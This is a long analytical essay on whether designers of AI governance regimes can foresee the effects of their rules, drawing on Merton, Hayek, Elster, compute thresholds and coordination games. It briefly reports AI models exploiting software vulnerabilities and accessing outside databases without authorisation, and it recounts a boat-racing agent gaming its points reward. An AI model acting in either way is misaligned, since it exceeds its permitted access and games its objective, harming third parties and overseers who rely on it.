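# Can designers of AI governance regimes anticipate the effects of the institutions they create?

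## What it means to foresee an institution's effects

An institution is a lasting set of rules that shapes what people and organisations do, together with the bodies that apply those rules. Examples include tax codes, central banks, arms treaties and company boards. Some institutions grew out of habit, with nobody in charge, while others have designers, the people who draft or negotiate rules to bring about certain effects. Sociologists and economists have long asked how well designers can predict what their rules will do. The question has recently become a practical one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

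Part of the difficulty is that designers write rules for systems that do not yet exist. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending American proposals, covers measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, which nobody has built. Other proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether that would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation in general, but its supporters face the same problem, because nobody can forecast the effects of a pause until its drafters decide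 what it prohibits.

Rules already in force have a milder form of the same problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that within about a year several risks had gone from hypothetical to documented, with AI models finding and exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and getting into outside databases without authorisation. It describes legislators as caught in an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know about risks, so that later legislators have more evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as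 a starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

This is a sensible way to depend less on forecasts, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly concludes that sound governance cannot rest on a single prediction of technical progress to 2030. But this approach still requires foresight, because anyone who votes for a disclosure law is counting on companies to disclose something informative and on somebody to use it.

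### The regimes in question

A governance regime is the set of laws, agreements, policies and bodies that together govern one activity. The American regime for frontier AI is a patchwork. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, lists a voluntary White House accord, California's statute (in effect since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027), annual independent audits in Illinois (from 2028) and several bills in Congress that have yet to pass. Across countries, designers have mostly reached for five kinds of instrument:

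- Statutes, such as SB 53.
- Export controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend access to its newest systems, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks.
- Treaties. For frontier AI these are still largely proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from nuclear inspection and non-proliferation: states without a certified regime for frontier AI could not import advanced chips.
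- Company policies, in which a developer promises to test its models and to take precautions if they turn out to be dangerous.
- Corporate structure, meaning who owns a developer and who can dismiss its managers.

The kinds overlap. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into duties officials can enforce.

Which models count as frontier AI also changes every few months, but a statute needs a test that a company's lawyers can apply. SB 53 uses a fixed threshold, covering general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The drafters of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, tried to plan for changes in the frontier. One version of the bill would have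 let a new Frontier Model Division set the threshold from 2027 onwards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The governor vetoed the final version, so no state body ever set a threshold under it.

### Unanticipated and unintended effects

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its modern form in a 1936 article on the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action, which he attributed to causes such as ignorance, error and preoccupation with immediate interests. Later writers mostly use "unintended consequences" as a synonym, but the two words differ. An unanticipated effect is one the designers did not expect, while an unintended effect is one they did not aim at, whether or not they expected it. Either kind may be welcome. Designers cannot aim at an effect that never occurred to them, so every unanticipated effect is also unintended, but they do foresee many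 unintended effects.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI, lists four ways the scheme might go wrong: it could burden small and open-source developers too heavily, established companies could capture the new supervisory unit, the state could abuse its power to demand reports, and development could move to countries with laxer rules. If a government adopted the scheme and a laboratory then moved abroad, the author would not have wanted that outcome but would have identified it beforehand as a risk.

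Walsh, Dong and Tumer (2019), in *Towards a Theory for Unintended Consequences in Engineering Design*, split the unintended effects further, into those that designers did not anticipate, those they anticipated and ignored, and those they anticipated and managed. As an example of good management, they cite aircraft engineers who choose a T-shaped tail knowing that it makes a dangerous kind of stall more likely, and who allow for this in the design. The AI proposal is at least an attempt to do the same, with a countermeasure for each listed danger. The split matters because better forecasting might help with effects that nobody anticipated, but it will not help with those that designers anticipated and ignored.

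*Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) argues that the phrase "unintended consequences" now mostly serves to hide consequences that designers ignored. The paper describes a conversation between a feminist scholar and an enthusiast for centrally controlled city traffic. She raises mass surveillance, the risk that one hack could spread across a whole city, and the pointlessness of rushing patients to hospitals where they will wait for hours. He agrees that there are always unintended consequences, and the discussion ends there. On Parvin and Pollock's account, the phrase has come to cover harms that people can predict but that fall outside the designers' speciality, and it lets designers acknowledge those harms without taking responsibility for them.

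The conversation is a composite of the two authors' own encounters, so it isn't evidence of how common the manoeuvre is. Still, one of the oldest standard examples of unintended consequences fits their complaint rather well. In 1692 the English Parliament considered a bill to help borrowers by cutting the maximum legal interest rate from 6 to 4 percent. John Locke urged its defeat. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, he argued that people would find ways round the law and borrowers would bear the cost, and that where people did obey it, less credit would be available. Whether or not his economics was right, he made this prediction while Parliament could still reject the bill.

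In October 2026, AI safety advocates said that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If a legislature had passed the original text and the advocates had proved right, it would have been odd to call the result unforeseen.

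This criticism has limits, because the opponents of any large bill will together predict almost every imaginable harm, and somebody can nearly always claim afterwards to have foreseen what happened. A warning counts for more if it named a particular harm and explained how it would happen, and if the designers had a way at the time to distinguish it from the warnings that proved wrong.

### What there is to foresee

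Foreseeing a rule's effects means predicting several things, each of which a designer can get right or wrong separately. These are the direction of the main effect (whether the rule reduces what it is meant to reduce), the size and timing of that effect, and the side effects, which are all the other changes the rule causes.

Designers can be right about the direction of an institution's effects, badly wrong about their size and timing, and unaware of a side effect. In an invented example, a country requires an independent laboratory to test every frontier model before release, to see whether it would help somebody make a weapon. The designers expect fewer dangerous releases. They forecast that a test will take three weeks and that the laboratory will block two models a year, starting at once. The only side effect they mention is the fee. The laboratory does block a dangerous model, but the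 country has very few qualified testers, so a test takes five months and the first refusal comes in the third year. The designers also fail to foresee that developers will respond to the queue by keeping their best models in-house for longer and using them for their own research, where the law does not apply and no outsider can examine them.

Whether the law did more good than harm may well depend on that side effect. This is one reason arguments over whether a rule "worked" are hard to settle. Its defenders can correctly cite the model it blocked, while its critics can correctly cite the models that went unexamined.

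The three also differ in how well they test foresight. Direction has only three possible answers (up, down or no change), so a designer who guessed would often be right, and a correct call deserves only modest credit. A forecast of size and timing is much easier to get wrong, so a correct one is more impressive. Side effects are hard to score because no designer could list them all, but one can check whether the effects the designers named occurred and whether any important ones occurred that they hadn't named.

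### Four questions for any institution

Six institutions offer a record to check these distinctions against. Three began before frontier AI: California's electricity market of the 1990s, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, with the trade in carbon credits that later touched it, and American export controls on computing. The other three are the European Union's AI Act, the nonprofit board of OpenAI, and Anthropic's policy on when to hold back its own models. They differ so much in kind that a comparison only makes sense if one asks the same things of each:

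1. What did the designers say would happen?
2. What did happen?
3. Who, if anyone, foresaw the difference?
4. What produced it?

All four questions are harder to answer than they look. Designers' public statements are partly salesmanship, since people who want votes for a bill have reason to promise a lot. Official texts are more guarded. The stated intent of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is "to create more transparency", and the same sentence adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". The legislature was claiming that the law would increase transparency and leaving safety partly to developers, so it would be unfair to fault it for failing to deliver safety it had not promised.

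Records of what happened under a governance regime often measure compliance. An official can easily count how many companies published a safety framework, but that count is weak evidence of whether their models became less dangerous. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that evaluation has to go beyond such counts, or governance stays "blind to its own effects".

Asking who foresaw the difference separates a failure of knowledge from a failure to listen. If nobody inside or outside the drafting room foresaw the effect, it may have been impossible to anticipate. If a critic had described it in print two years earlier, we should ask why the designers went ahead. They may never have read the critic, or they may have read the warning and disbelieved it, or believed it and judged the effect an acceptable tradeoff. Explaining what produced the difference requires a mechanism, a chain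 of who did what in response to which rule, and not just the observation that the world is complex.

### Three traps

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This bias makes designers look more foolish than they were, and it also makes critics look wiser, because readers remember the warning that came true and forget the ones that didn't. The best protection is to rely on documents written before the outcome and to read all of a critic's predictions, not just the famous one.

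A subtler error is to judge an institution's effects by comparing the outcome with the plan. Walsh and colleagues define an unintended consequence as the difference between what the designers intended and what the system did, which is convenient because it requires only the plan and the result. Merton's earlier definition was stricter. He wrote that, rigorously speaking, the consequences of an action are only "those elements which would not have occurred had the action not taken place". Applying his definition requires knowing what would have happened without the institution, and this can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a country has 100 serious AI incidents a year and passes a law that its designers expect to prevent 40 of them, leaving 60. The next year there are 120. Compared with the plan, the law has failed and may even have backfired. But if more capable models would have raised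 the total to 160 without the law, then it prevented 40 incidents, as its designers expected. They were wrong about how much the technology would increase the number of incidents.

Nobody observes the 160, so researchers estimate such figures by looking at places or firms that a rule did not cover, or by extending the trend from before it began. Such estimates are hard to make for frontier AI because a handful of companies build the models and sell them almost everywhere. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Some had been doing so voluntarily for years, so the law may have had a large effect on whether a framework appeared in 2026, or no effect at all.

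The available examples are also skewed, because people write books about policies that went spectacularly wrong and seldom about ones that did roughly what their drafters expected. Walsh and colleagues collected eleven examples of unintended consequences from the literature. In one, a rule adopted after the *Titanic* sank required more lifeboats, which made a ship unstable enough to capsize. People saw nine of the eleven as bad and two as good. We can learn much more from that ratio about what writers find worth recording than about institutions. Successful warnings also go unrecorded. If Anthropic removes the provisions that alarmed its critics, the harm they predicted will never happen, and historians will have no failure to describe.

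The six institutions are a biased sample in this way, since several are well known because something went wrong. They can show how forecasts fail, but estimating how often forecasts fail requires evidence about ordinary, forgotten rules.

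## Theoretical arguments that designers cannot foresee enough

The historical record is skewed towards spectacular failures, so it can't show alone how much designers can foresee. Several writers have argued from general premises instead. Their conclusions range from advice to be careful to a recommendation to abandon institutional design. Most of their arguments succeed against only some kinds of forecast.

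### Missing knowledge

Merton's 1936 article lists five sources of unanticipated effects:

- Ignorance. People act without the relevant facts, often because finding out would take longer than they have.
- Error. They misread the situation, commonly by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- Immediate interest. They want the intended result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow.
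- Basic values. They feel bound to act in a certain way and treat the consequences as beside the point.
- Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Marx, whose prediction of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which made the prediction less accurate.

Designers are prone to all five sources of surprise, so any large reform will probably produce some unexpected effects. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish much of a limit on foresight. Error, interest and values are failings of people who could have known better, and a careful drafter or a hostile opposition can catch some of the results. Only ignorance and self-defeating prediction limit what a conscientious designer could know, and ignorance does so only when no affordable research would remove it.

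The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central authority can't collect some of the knowledge it needs to use resources well. This is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has a half-empty hold. The people on the spot have it, in scattered and often contradictory pieces. Statistics can't capture it, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Circumstances also keep changing. Hayek concludes that no central planner can direct production as well as many separate people who adjust to prices. If a source of tin dries up, for example, the price of tin rises, and users economise without anyone telling them why.

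Part of Hayek's argument against central economic planning also applies to AI law, although someone drafting an AI law needs to know much less than a planner does. A rule about which tests to run on which model depends on what the company's engineers know about that model, and a disclosure form will collect only the information its fields cover. Hayek's remedy, leaving the decision to the person on the spot, applies less well. It works for tin because users can judge from the price how scarce tin has become. No price reflects how much harm a developer's model might do to strangers, so the remedy would leave the decision to the party that knows most about the model but would not suffer most of the harm.

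Hayek thought some social prediction was possible. In 1945 he observed that statistical aggregates are far more stable than the detail beneath them, and he attributed this to people's constant adjustments. In his 1974 Nobel lecture he accepted that economists can make "pattern predictions". A designer could reasonably expect a tax on AI chips to reduce chip purchases without knowing which firms would cut back.

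### Learning by experiment, and Elster's objection

If theory can't predict what a reform will do, reformers could try it on a small scale and see. In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper built an approach to politics on this idea and called it piecemeal social engineering. He thought nobody could predict the long-run course of a society, partly because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. But he thought people could make limited reforms, compare the results with what they had expected, and correct mistakes while they were still small.

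The political theorist Jon Elster argued that it doesn't solve the problem. Elster (1988), in *Consequences of constitutional choice*, developed the point from Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville wanted to know whether democracy was better than monarchy or aristocracy. For that, Elster writes, local, partial, short-term or transitional effects will not do, and one must compare democracy "as a going concern" with the other regimes as going concerns. What Tocqueville needed, then, were the opposites: global, net, long-term and steady-state effects. A related essay, Elster's *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, contends that incremental planning and social engineering are inadequate responses to uncertainty about the outcomes of policy. Put together, the argument runs:

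1. To choose a major institution rationally, reformers must know its global, net, long-term and steady-state effects.
2. Social theory is too weak to predict those effects.
3. Small trials reveal only local, partial, short-term and transitional effects.
4. The effects that trials reveal can differ from the effects that matter, even in direction.
5. So reformers can't rationally choose major institutions by their consequences.

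To illustrate each contrast, suppose a country with thirty AI developers is considering a law that would require all of them to report serious incidents to a public agency. It first runs a one-year pilot with three volunteer developers.

A rule can affect a few companies differently than it would affect all of them. During the pilot, three companies publish their incidents and twenty-seven publish nothing. Customers assume the three are careless, and one of them loses a large contract, so the pilot makes reporting look bad for business. Under the full law, every company would report, none would stand out, and most of that disadvantage would disappear.

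The evaluators measure only part of the effect. They check whether the companies learn from one another's reports, and they find that repeat incidents fell by a fifth. They don't check whether company lawyers have told engineers to stop looking for faults because the companies only have to report the faults they find. The net effect on safety is the gain from learning minus the loss from not looking for faults, and it could be negative.

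An institution's short-term effects can differ from its long-term effects. In the pilot year, companies' reports are frank, but after several years injured customers have begun to use them in court and companies write them with a judge in mind. Similarly, a reviewer of Elster's books noted in the London Review of Books (1991) that London's M25 motorway eased congestion at first, which tempted drivers into more journeys.

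Effects can also be transitional or steady-state. In the first months, engineers clear a backlog of old incidents, so the count doubles and newspapers announce a crisis. The doubling doesn't reflect how the law works once people are used to it. This contrast is easy to confuse with the previous one, but frankness declines because lawsuits build up under the law, whereas the backlog comes from the switch to the new law and then disappears.

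A government that relied on this pilot would conclude that reporting makes companies lose business and makes AI safer, and both conclusions could be wrong.

As an objection to Popper, the claim about trials is too strong, because evaluators can design a trial to come closer to the effects that matter. They can apply the rule to every company in one region, measure more outcomes, run the trial for longer and discard the first year. This is expensive and never works perfectly, but it may be good enough for many ordinary policies. Frontier AI is close to the worst case, since there is no separate region to experiment on and a ten-year trial would outlast the technology. Elster also shows only that small-scale and full-scale effects can differ, not how often they do.

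Elster's demand for complete knowledge also looks excessive, and he partly concedes this. In the same essay, he accepts that fine-tuned central planning is unfeasible but allows that coarse macroeconomic planning can succeed, at least compared with doing nothing. He concludes that justice, more than expected results, should guide fundamental political choices. That approach is a serious option for the right to vote, but it is less useful for a rule about testing AI models, since hardly anyone would want such a rule for its own sake.

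Popper's method also requires that reformers can undo their mistakes, but some institutions exist to make decisions hard to undo. Elster retells the biblical story of King Darius, who signed a decree that nobody could alter and then had to throw Daniel to the lions. Ideally, people could break a binding rule for good reasons but not for bad ones. Elster writes that he knows of no institutional way to ensure this. A company that promises to stop training if its model becomes dangerous faces the same problem. A promise that is easy to revise may not hold when profits are at stake, but one that is hard to revise could bind the company to a badly chosen danger threshold for years.

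### Rules in other people's hands

Political scientists often explain institutions by their effects, for example by reasoning that a country has an independent central bank because such banks keep inflation down. *The Limits of Design* (Pierson 2011, first published in 2000) argues that this kind of explanation is plausible only if conditions were favourable when the designers made their choices, or if learning or competition can correct the institution later. If neither holds, we should not expect an institution to match its designers' purposes. A firm with bad internal rules may go bankrupt and lose its market to better-run rivals, but a country with a bad statute usually keeps it.

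*Incomplete Designs* (Reich, 2016) identifies one way the mismatch arises. Reformers who distrust an institution's decisions write rules to improve them, but whoever fills in the details and applies the rules may be no more competent or willing than that institution. For example, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gives foreigners procedural rights when the police arrest them, to counter governments' tendency to favour their own people. In the United States, state and local governments often have to make the necessary changes. Many saw little benefit in protecting foreigners and did too little, which put the country in breach of the treaty.

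But foresight seems to have been possible in this case. A treaty meant to overcome local indifference had an obvious weakness if it relied on indifferent local governments, and a drafter could have spotted it by asking who would have to carry out the treaty. Reich similarly wants designers to plan for the decisions they leave to others, rather than ignore the problem or give up on design.

*Against Design*, by Devins, Koppl and colleagues, argues that "optimal" legal design is an illusion. Hayek and the economist James Buchanan believed that people could deliberately choose good legal rules even though nobody could plan a market, but the paper denies that law is an exception. It argues that people keep finding new uses for a rule as circumstances change, and that many of those circumstances don't exist when the rule is drafted. Nobody can therefore list the rule's future uses in advance,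 and without that list designers can't work out which rule would be best over the long run.

Their main example is the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. In the 1960s judges interpreted it in new ways in civil rights cases. Those interpretations later gave legal support to the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. In the "War on Drugs", officials used that act disproportionately against African Americans, the group that the earlier interpretations had helped.

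The case is striking, but the judges correctly expected their rulings to let Congress ban discrimination by private businesses such as hotels. They missed a side effect that depended on a law Congress had yet to write. Devins and colleagues argue persuasively that a complete list of future uses is impossible, but an incomplete list can still be useful. A car designer, for example, can foresee crashes without being able to list everything people will do with a car.

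The authors also admit in a footnote that their argument applies to itself, since they can't know what their theory will lead to, and they describe publishing it as a leap of faith. Their advice creates a more serious problem. They recommend cultivating institutions with diversity, redundancy and resilience, because these attributes may better predict performance in unforeseen situations. That is a forecast about the effects of institutions. It may be a good one, but they can't consistently make it and also hold that nobody can anticipate anything useful.

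### What the Rational Design project found

The Rational Design project set out to show that designers of international institutions know roughly what they are doing. It asked why these institutions differ so much, for instance why some admit every state and others only a few. It proposed that states choose features to suit the problem they face, and made specific conjectures, such as that rules become more flexible when the future is more uncertain. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, report that nearly 70 percent of the findings from eight case studies strongly supported the conjectures and about 11 percent strongly contradicted them.

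The organisers had expected states to restrict membership to keep cheats out when cheating was a serious danger, but all three case studies that examined this contradicted it. For example, if German factories are polluting a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement that excludes Germany is useless to the Dutch. The conjecture about flexibility did best, with support in all five studies that tested it. This suggests that negotiators often know they can't predict events and allow for it in the treaty.

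The political scientist Alexander Wendt thought the project was addressing a different question from the pessimists', so a success rate of 70 percent may not refute them. His *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001) points out that explaining institutions is about the past, while making them is about the future. Designers need to know which institutions are effective and which values to pursue, and the project was not mainly about either. Wendt is right about this, because a finding that states facing uncertainty write flexible treaties is evidence that their choices had a logic, not that the treaties then did what the states hoped.

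The 70 percent figure also comes from studies of existing institutions, not from a record of forecasts. Koremenos and colleagues wrote nearly all the conjectures before the case studies began, which guards against fitting theory to results. But the organisers asked contributors to concentrate on the conjectures that their cases addressed most directly. The project is therefore decent evidence against the idea that institutions are accidents, but weak evidence about how well anybody predicts their effects.

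### When a proxy parts from its purpose

Many rules go wrong because they rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity or defined term that stands in for the rule's real aim. Drafters may want to prevent dangerous driving, for example, but police and courts need something they can check, so the drafters write a speed limit. The Institute for Law and AI's *The governance misspecification problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases in which a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The name comes from AI research, where a system sometimes pursues the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they had in mind. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses, which scored more points than finishing the race.

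Some mismatch between a rule's proxy and its purpose is normal and often worth accepting. A speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can understand it. The argument for pessimism is that drafters choose a proxy that fits the technology they know, and when the technology changes, the fit gets worse in ways they could not have predicted.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a clear example of designers failing to foresee enough. American record companies and equipment makers had argued for years over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress settled the dispute with a compromise that let consumers make copies but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. According to a Senate report, the Act was also meant to stop people from making digital copies of digital copies. Congress assumed that the digital audio tape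 recorder would soon be in every home, and it wrote detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices". It defined these as devices able to copy a "digital musical recording", a term that excluded recordings stored on any object containing computer programs, including computer hard drives.

The Act became obsolete in less than six years, because the tape recorder never caught on and people began to keep music on computers. When the record industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the player, because it copied files only from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the law by passing the music through a computer, but they thought the text required it.

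Congress could hardly have predicted the Rio, but the exclusion of hard drives shows that the drafters had at least thought about computers. They based a definition on the one device they expected to prevail. *The governance misspecification problem* similarly blames Congress for overconfidence about a technology that few people had yet adopted.

In other cases, a rule fails because of how the people subject to it respond. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never legally "in orbit". The missile could also evade American early-warning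 systems. Designers have a better chance of foreseeing this kind of failure than a change in technology, because they know who will look for loopholes and why.

Proxies can also cover too much. Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon noticed, and the legislature replaced the law.

A compute threshold, such as SB 53's line at 10^26 operations, can err in both directions. As computing gets cheaper, more harmless models cross the line, and as training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models below it. The cost of training a system to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. American officials had the same problem with export thresholds for supercomputers in the 1990s. California's threshold will probably stop being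 useful too, although nobody can say in which year.

One reply is that designers can predict that a proxy will eventually stop serving the rule's purpose, even if they can't predict how. They can prepare for this by stating that purpose in the text, scheduling reviews and letting an agency update the numbers. But there is little evidence that these remedies work. The Institute for Law and AI's article acknowledges that there is little empirical research on purpose clauses, and that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. It also doesn't compare its failed rules with rules that aged well, so it can't show how often misspecification happens.

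### Acting early in a complex system

Updating a rule helps only if there is still time to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, governments could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and users depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and if it holds, designers never know enough about a technology while they can still easily change it.

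Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the effects of AI are especially hard to foresee because AI systems and their surroundings are complex systems. In such systems many parts interact, and the behavior of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Output can feed back into input, as when algorithms that forecast house prices influence the prices they later learn from. A fault can also cascade, since many products rely on the same model and may fail together. The authors conclude that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause.

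Their best evidence concerns AI capabilities. As developers increase a model's size, data and computing power, its average error in predicting text falls along a fairly regular curve, but the specific abilities it gains are much harder to predict. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models solved about 2 percent of them, and then OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 percent.

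This is a good argument against forecasting details, such as the timing that Tao got wrong, but a poor one against all forecasts. The paper's own evidence includes the average error, which researchers can predict quite well. As with Hayek's aggregates, the total varies less than the details.

Kolt and colleagues want governments to act early, on incomplete information, as they do when they close borders at the start of a pandemic. The case for acting may weaken with time even as the facts become clearer, because closing borders achieves little once the disease has spread. That seems right for pandemics, but only if officials can tell an early pandemic from a false alarm and have a fair idea of what closing a border does. An early AI law would also intervene in a complex system, with feedback and cascades of its own, so the argument from complexity gives no general reason to favour early action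 over delay.

The other half of Kolt and colleagues' answer is adaptive governance, meaning rules that officials revise as they learn. They find some provision for this in every major framework they examine. The risk framework from America's standards institute, for example, is labelled a "living document". But flexible rules can also be easy to revoke. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. Kolt and colleagues also observe that the frameworks don't specify what information should lead to a change. They think this openness may be sensible, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But it means designers must predict how future officials will use their discretion, which is the kind of decision Reich warned about.

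### Comparing is easier than predicting

All these arguments concern whether designers can know what an institution will do. People choosing between institutions often need only know which is likely to work better. Reich notes that because every institution is imperfect, only comparative analysis is meaningful. A comparison can be reliable even when the forecasts for both institutions are very poor, because some of the uncertainty affects both equally and cancels out.

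Suppose a country will have between 60 and 300 serious AI incidents next year if it does nothing, depending on how capable the models become. Independent audits would prevent 20 to 30 percent of them, and a disclosure law would prevent 5 to 10 percent. The country should then expect 42 to 240 incidents with audits and 54 to 285 with disclosure. Audits prevent more incidents in every case, even though these ranges are nearly worthless as predictions and overlap almost entirely. If *N* is the number of incidents without any law, audits leave at most 0.80*N* and disclosure leaves at least 0.90*N*, so audits prevent at least 0.10*N* more, whatever *N* is.

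Comparing policies in this way answers part of Elster's argument and much of the argument from complexity, but only if the unknown, *N*, is the same under both. If audits drive developers abroad, *N* differs between the two policies, and the designer must again predict a side effect. Comparison therefore works best between similar rules over a short period, such as two versions of a reporting duty, and worst between whole regimes over decades, where almost nothing cancels out. Elster was already asking for a comparison between democracy and its rivals as established systems, which was demanding because it was so large.

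Anyone who says that regulation has unforeseeable effects should grant that leaving frontier AI unregulated does too. If designers could foresee nothing, the pessimists' arguments would support caution about new rules no more than enthusiasm for them.

These arguments weaken some claims of foresight more than others. They are strong against any claim to know an institution's effects decades ahead or to have listed all its side effects, and fairly strong against precise forecasts of the size and timing of effects when the technology is changing fast. They are weak against a claim to know only the direction of effects over the next few years, particularly if the designer has asked who will apply the rule and who would gain by evading it. But even that claim becomes doubtful when each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, because the same rule can then lead to more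 than one stable outcome.

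## How the choices of many actors make effects hard to foresee

A company deciding whether to obey a costly safety rule will think about the fine for breaking it and about its rivals, because if it complies alone it may lose customers and staff to companies that don't. The rivals face the same decision, and each is guessing what the others will do. Whoever wrote the rule therefore has to forecast what these companies expect of one another, which the text of the rule doesn't determine. Two countries could pass identical laws, and most companies could comply in one and evade the law in the other, even if every company judged its own interests correctly.

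Game theorists call a pattern of choices an equilibrium if no actor would gain by changing its own choice alone. A designer who knows the actors' incentives can often work out what they will do when there is only one equilibrium, but knowing the incentives isn't enough when there are several.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to race ahead or slow down for safety work. Each cell below gives the value of the outcome to A and then to B, in arbitrary units.

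| Coordination problem | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by matching B's choice. If B slows, A gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing, and if B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. The same is true for B, so there are two equilibria, one where both slow and one where both race. Both companies prefer the first, but A will slow only if it trusts B enough to do the same. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is better only when *p* is above two thirds.

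Now raise the reward for racing while the other company slows, from 3 to 5:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 5 rather than 4 if B slows and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would be better off if both slowed. Trust no longer helps, because A would race even if it were certain B would slow.

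In a coordination problem, a public signal may be enough to change what everyone does. When OpenAI's employees signed a letter in 2023 threatening to leave unless the board reinstated their chief executive, each signature made it safer for the next person to sign. In a prisoner's dilemma, a signal achieves nothing, so a rule has to change the payoffs.

*Constitutional stability* (Ordeshook 1992) takes up the political theorist Russell Hardin's idea that a constitution is better understood as a coordinating device than as a contract. No outside power enforces a constitution, so officials obey it largely because they expect other people to obey it and to resist anyone who doesn't. Drafters can't write that expectation into the text. But Ordeshook also argues that institutional details limit where a political system can end up, even when voting is unstable. A designer may therefore be able to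 rule out some outcomes but not to predict which of the others will occur.

### The minimum-effort experiments

Payoff tables don't show which equilibrium people will reach, so economists have tried to find out in the laboratory. In the best-known experiments, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, each member of a group privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars:

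payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Villagers who each build one stretch of a dyke face a similar problem, because the water comes over the lowest stretch and any extra height elsewhere is wasted. In the game, if all players choose effort level 7, each earns 0.60 + 1.40 − 0.70 = $1.30. If all choose level 1, each earns 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.10 = $0.70. A player always does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, so there are seven equilibria, one for each level of effort.

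This is a coordination problem in which every player prefers the outcome where all choose 7, and no one can gain by deviating from it. A player who drops to 6 while the others stay at 7 earns $1.20 instead of $1.30. But choosing 7 is risky, because it earns only $0.10 if a single other player chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees $0.70.

The researchers ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 students, for ten rounds, and announced the lowest effort after each round. In the first round 31 percent of the students chose an effort of 7 and only 2 percent chose 1. But in groups of that size a few cautious people set the minimum for everybody, and no group started with a minimum above 4. The others saw their extra effort wasted and cut back. Within a few rounds the lowest effort in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72 percent of the students were choosing 1.

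Pairs behaved very differently. Twelve of fourteen pairs settled on 7 when the same two people played together repeatedly, but the results were mixed when players got a new partner each round.

The payoff formula was the same throughout. Someone who predicted from the payoffs that people would reach the outcome that was best for everyone would have been right about most of the fixed pairs but wrong about every large group.

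Later experimenters found ways to improve coordination:

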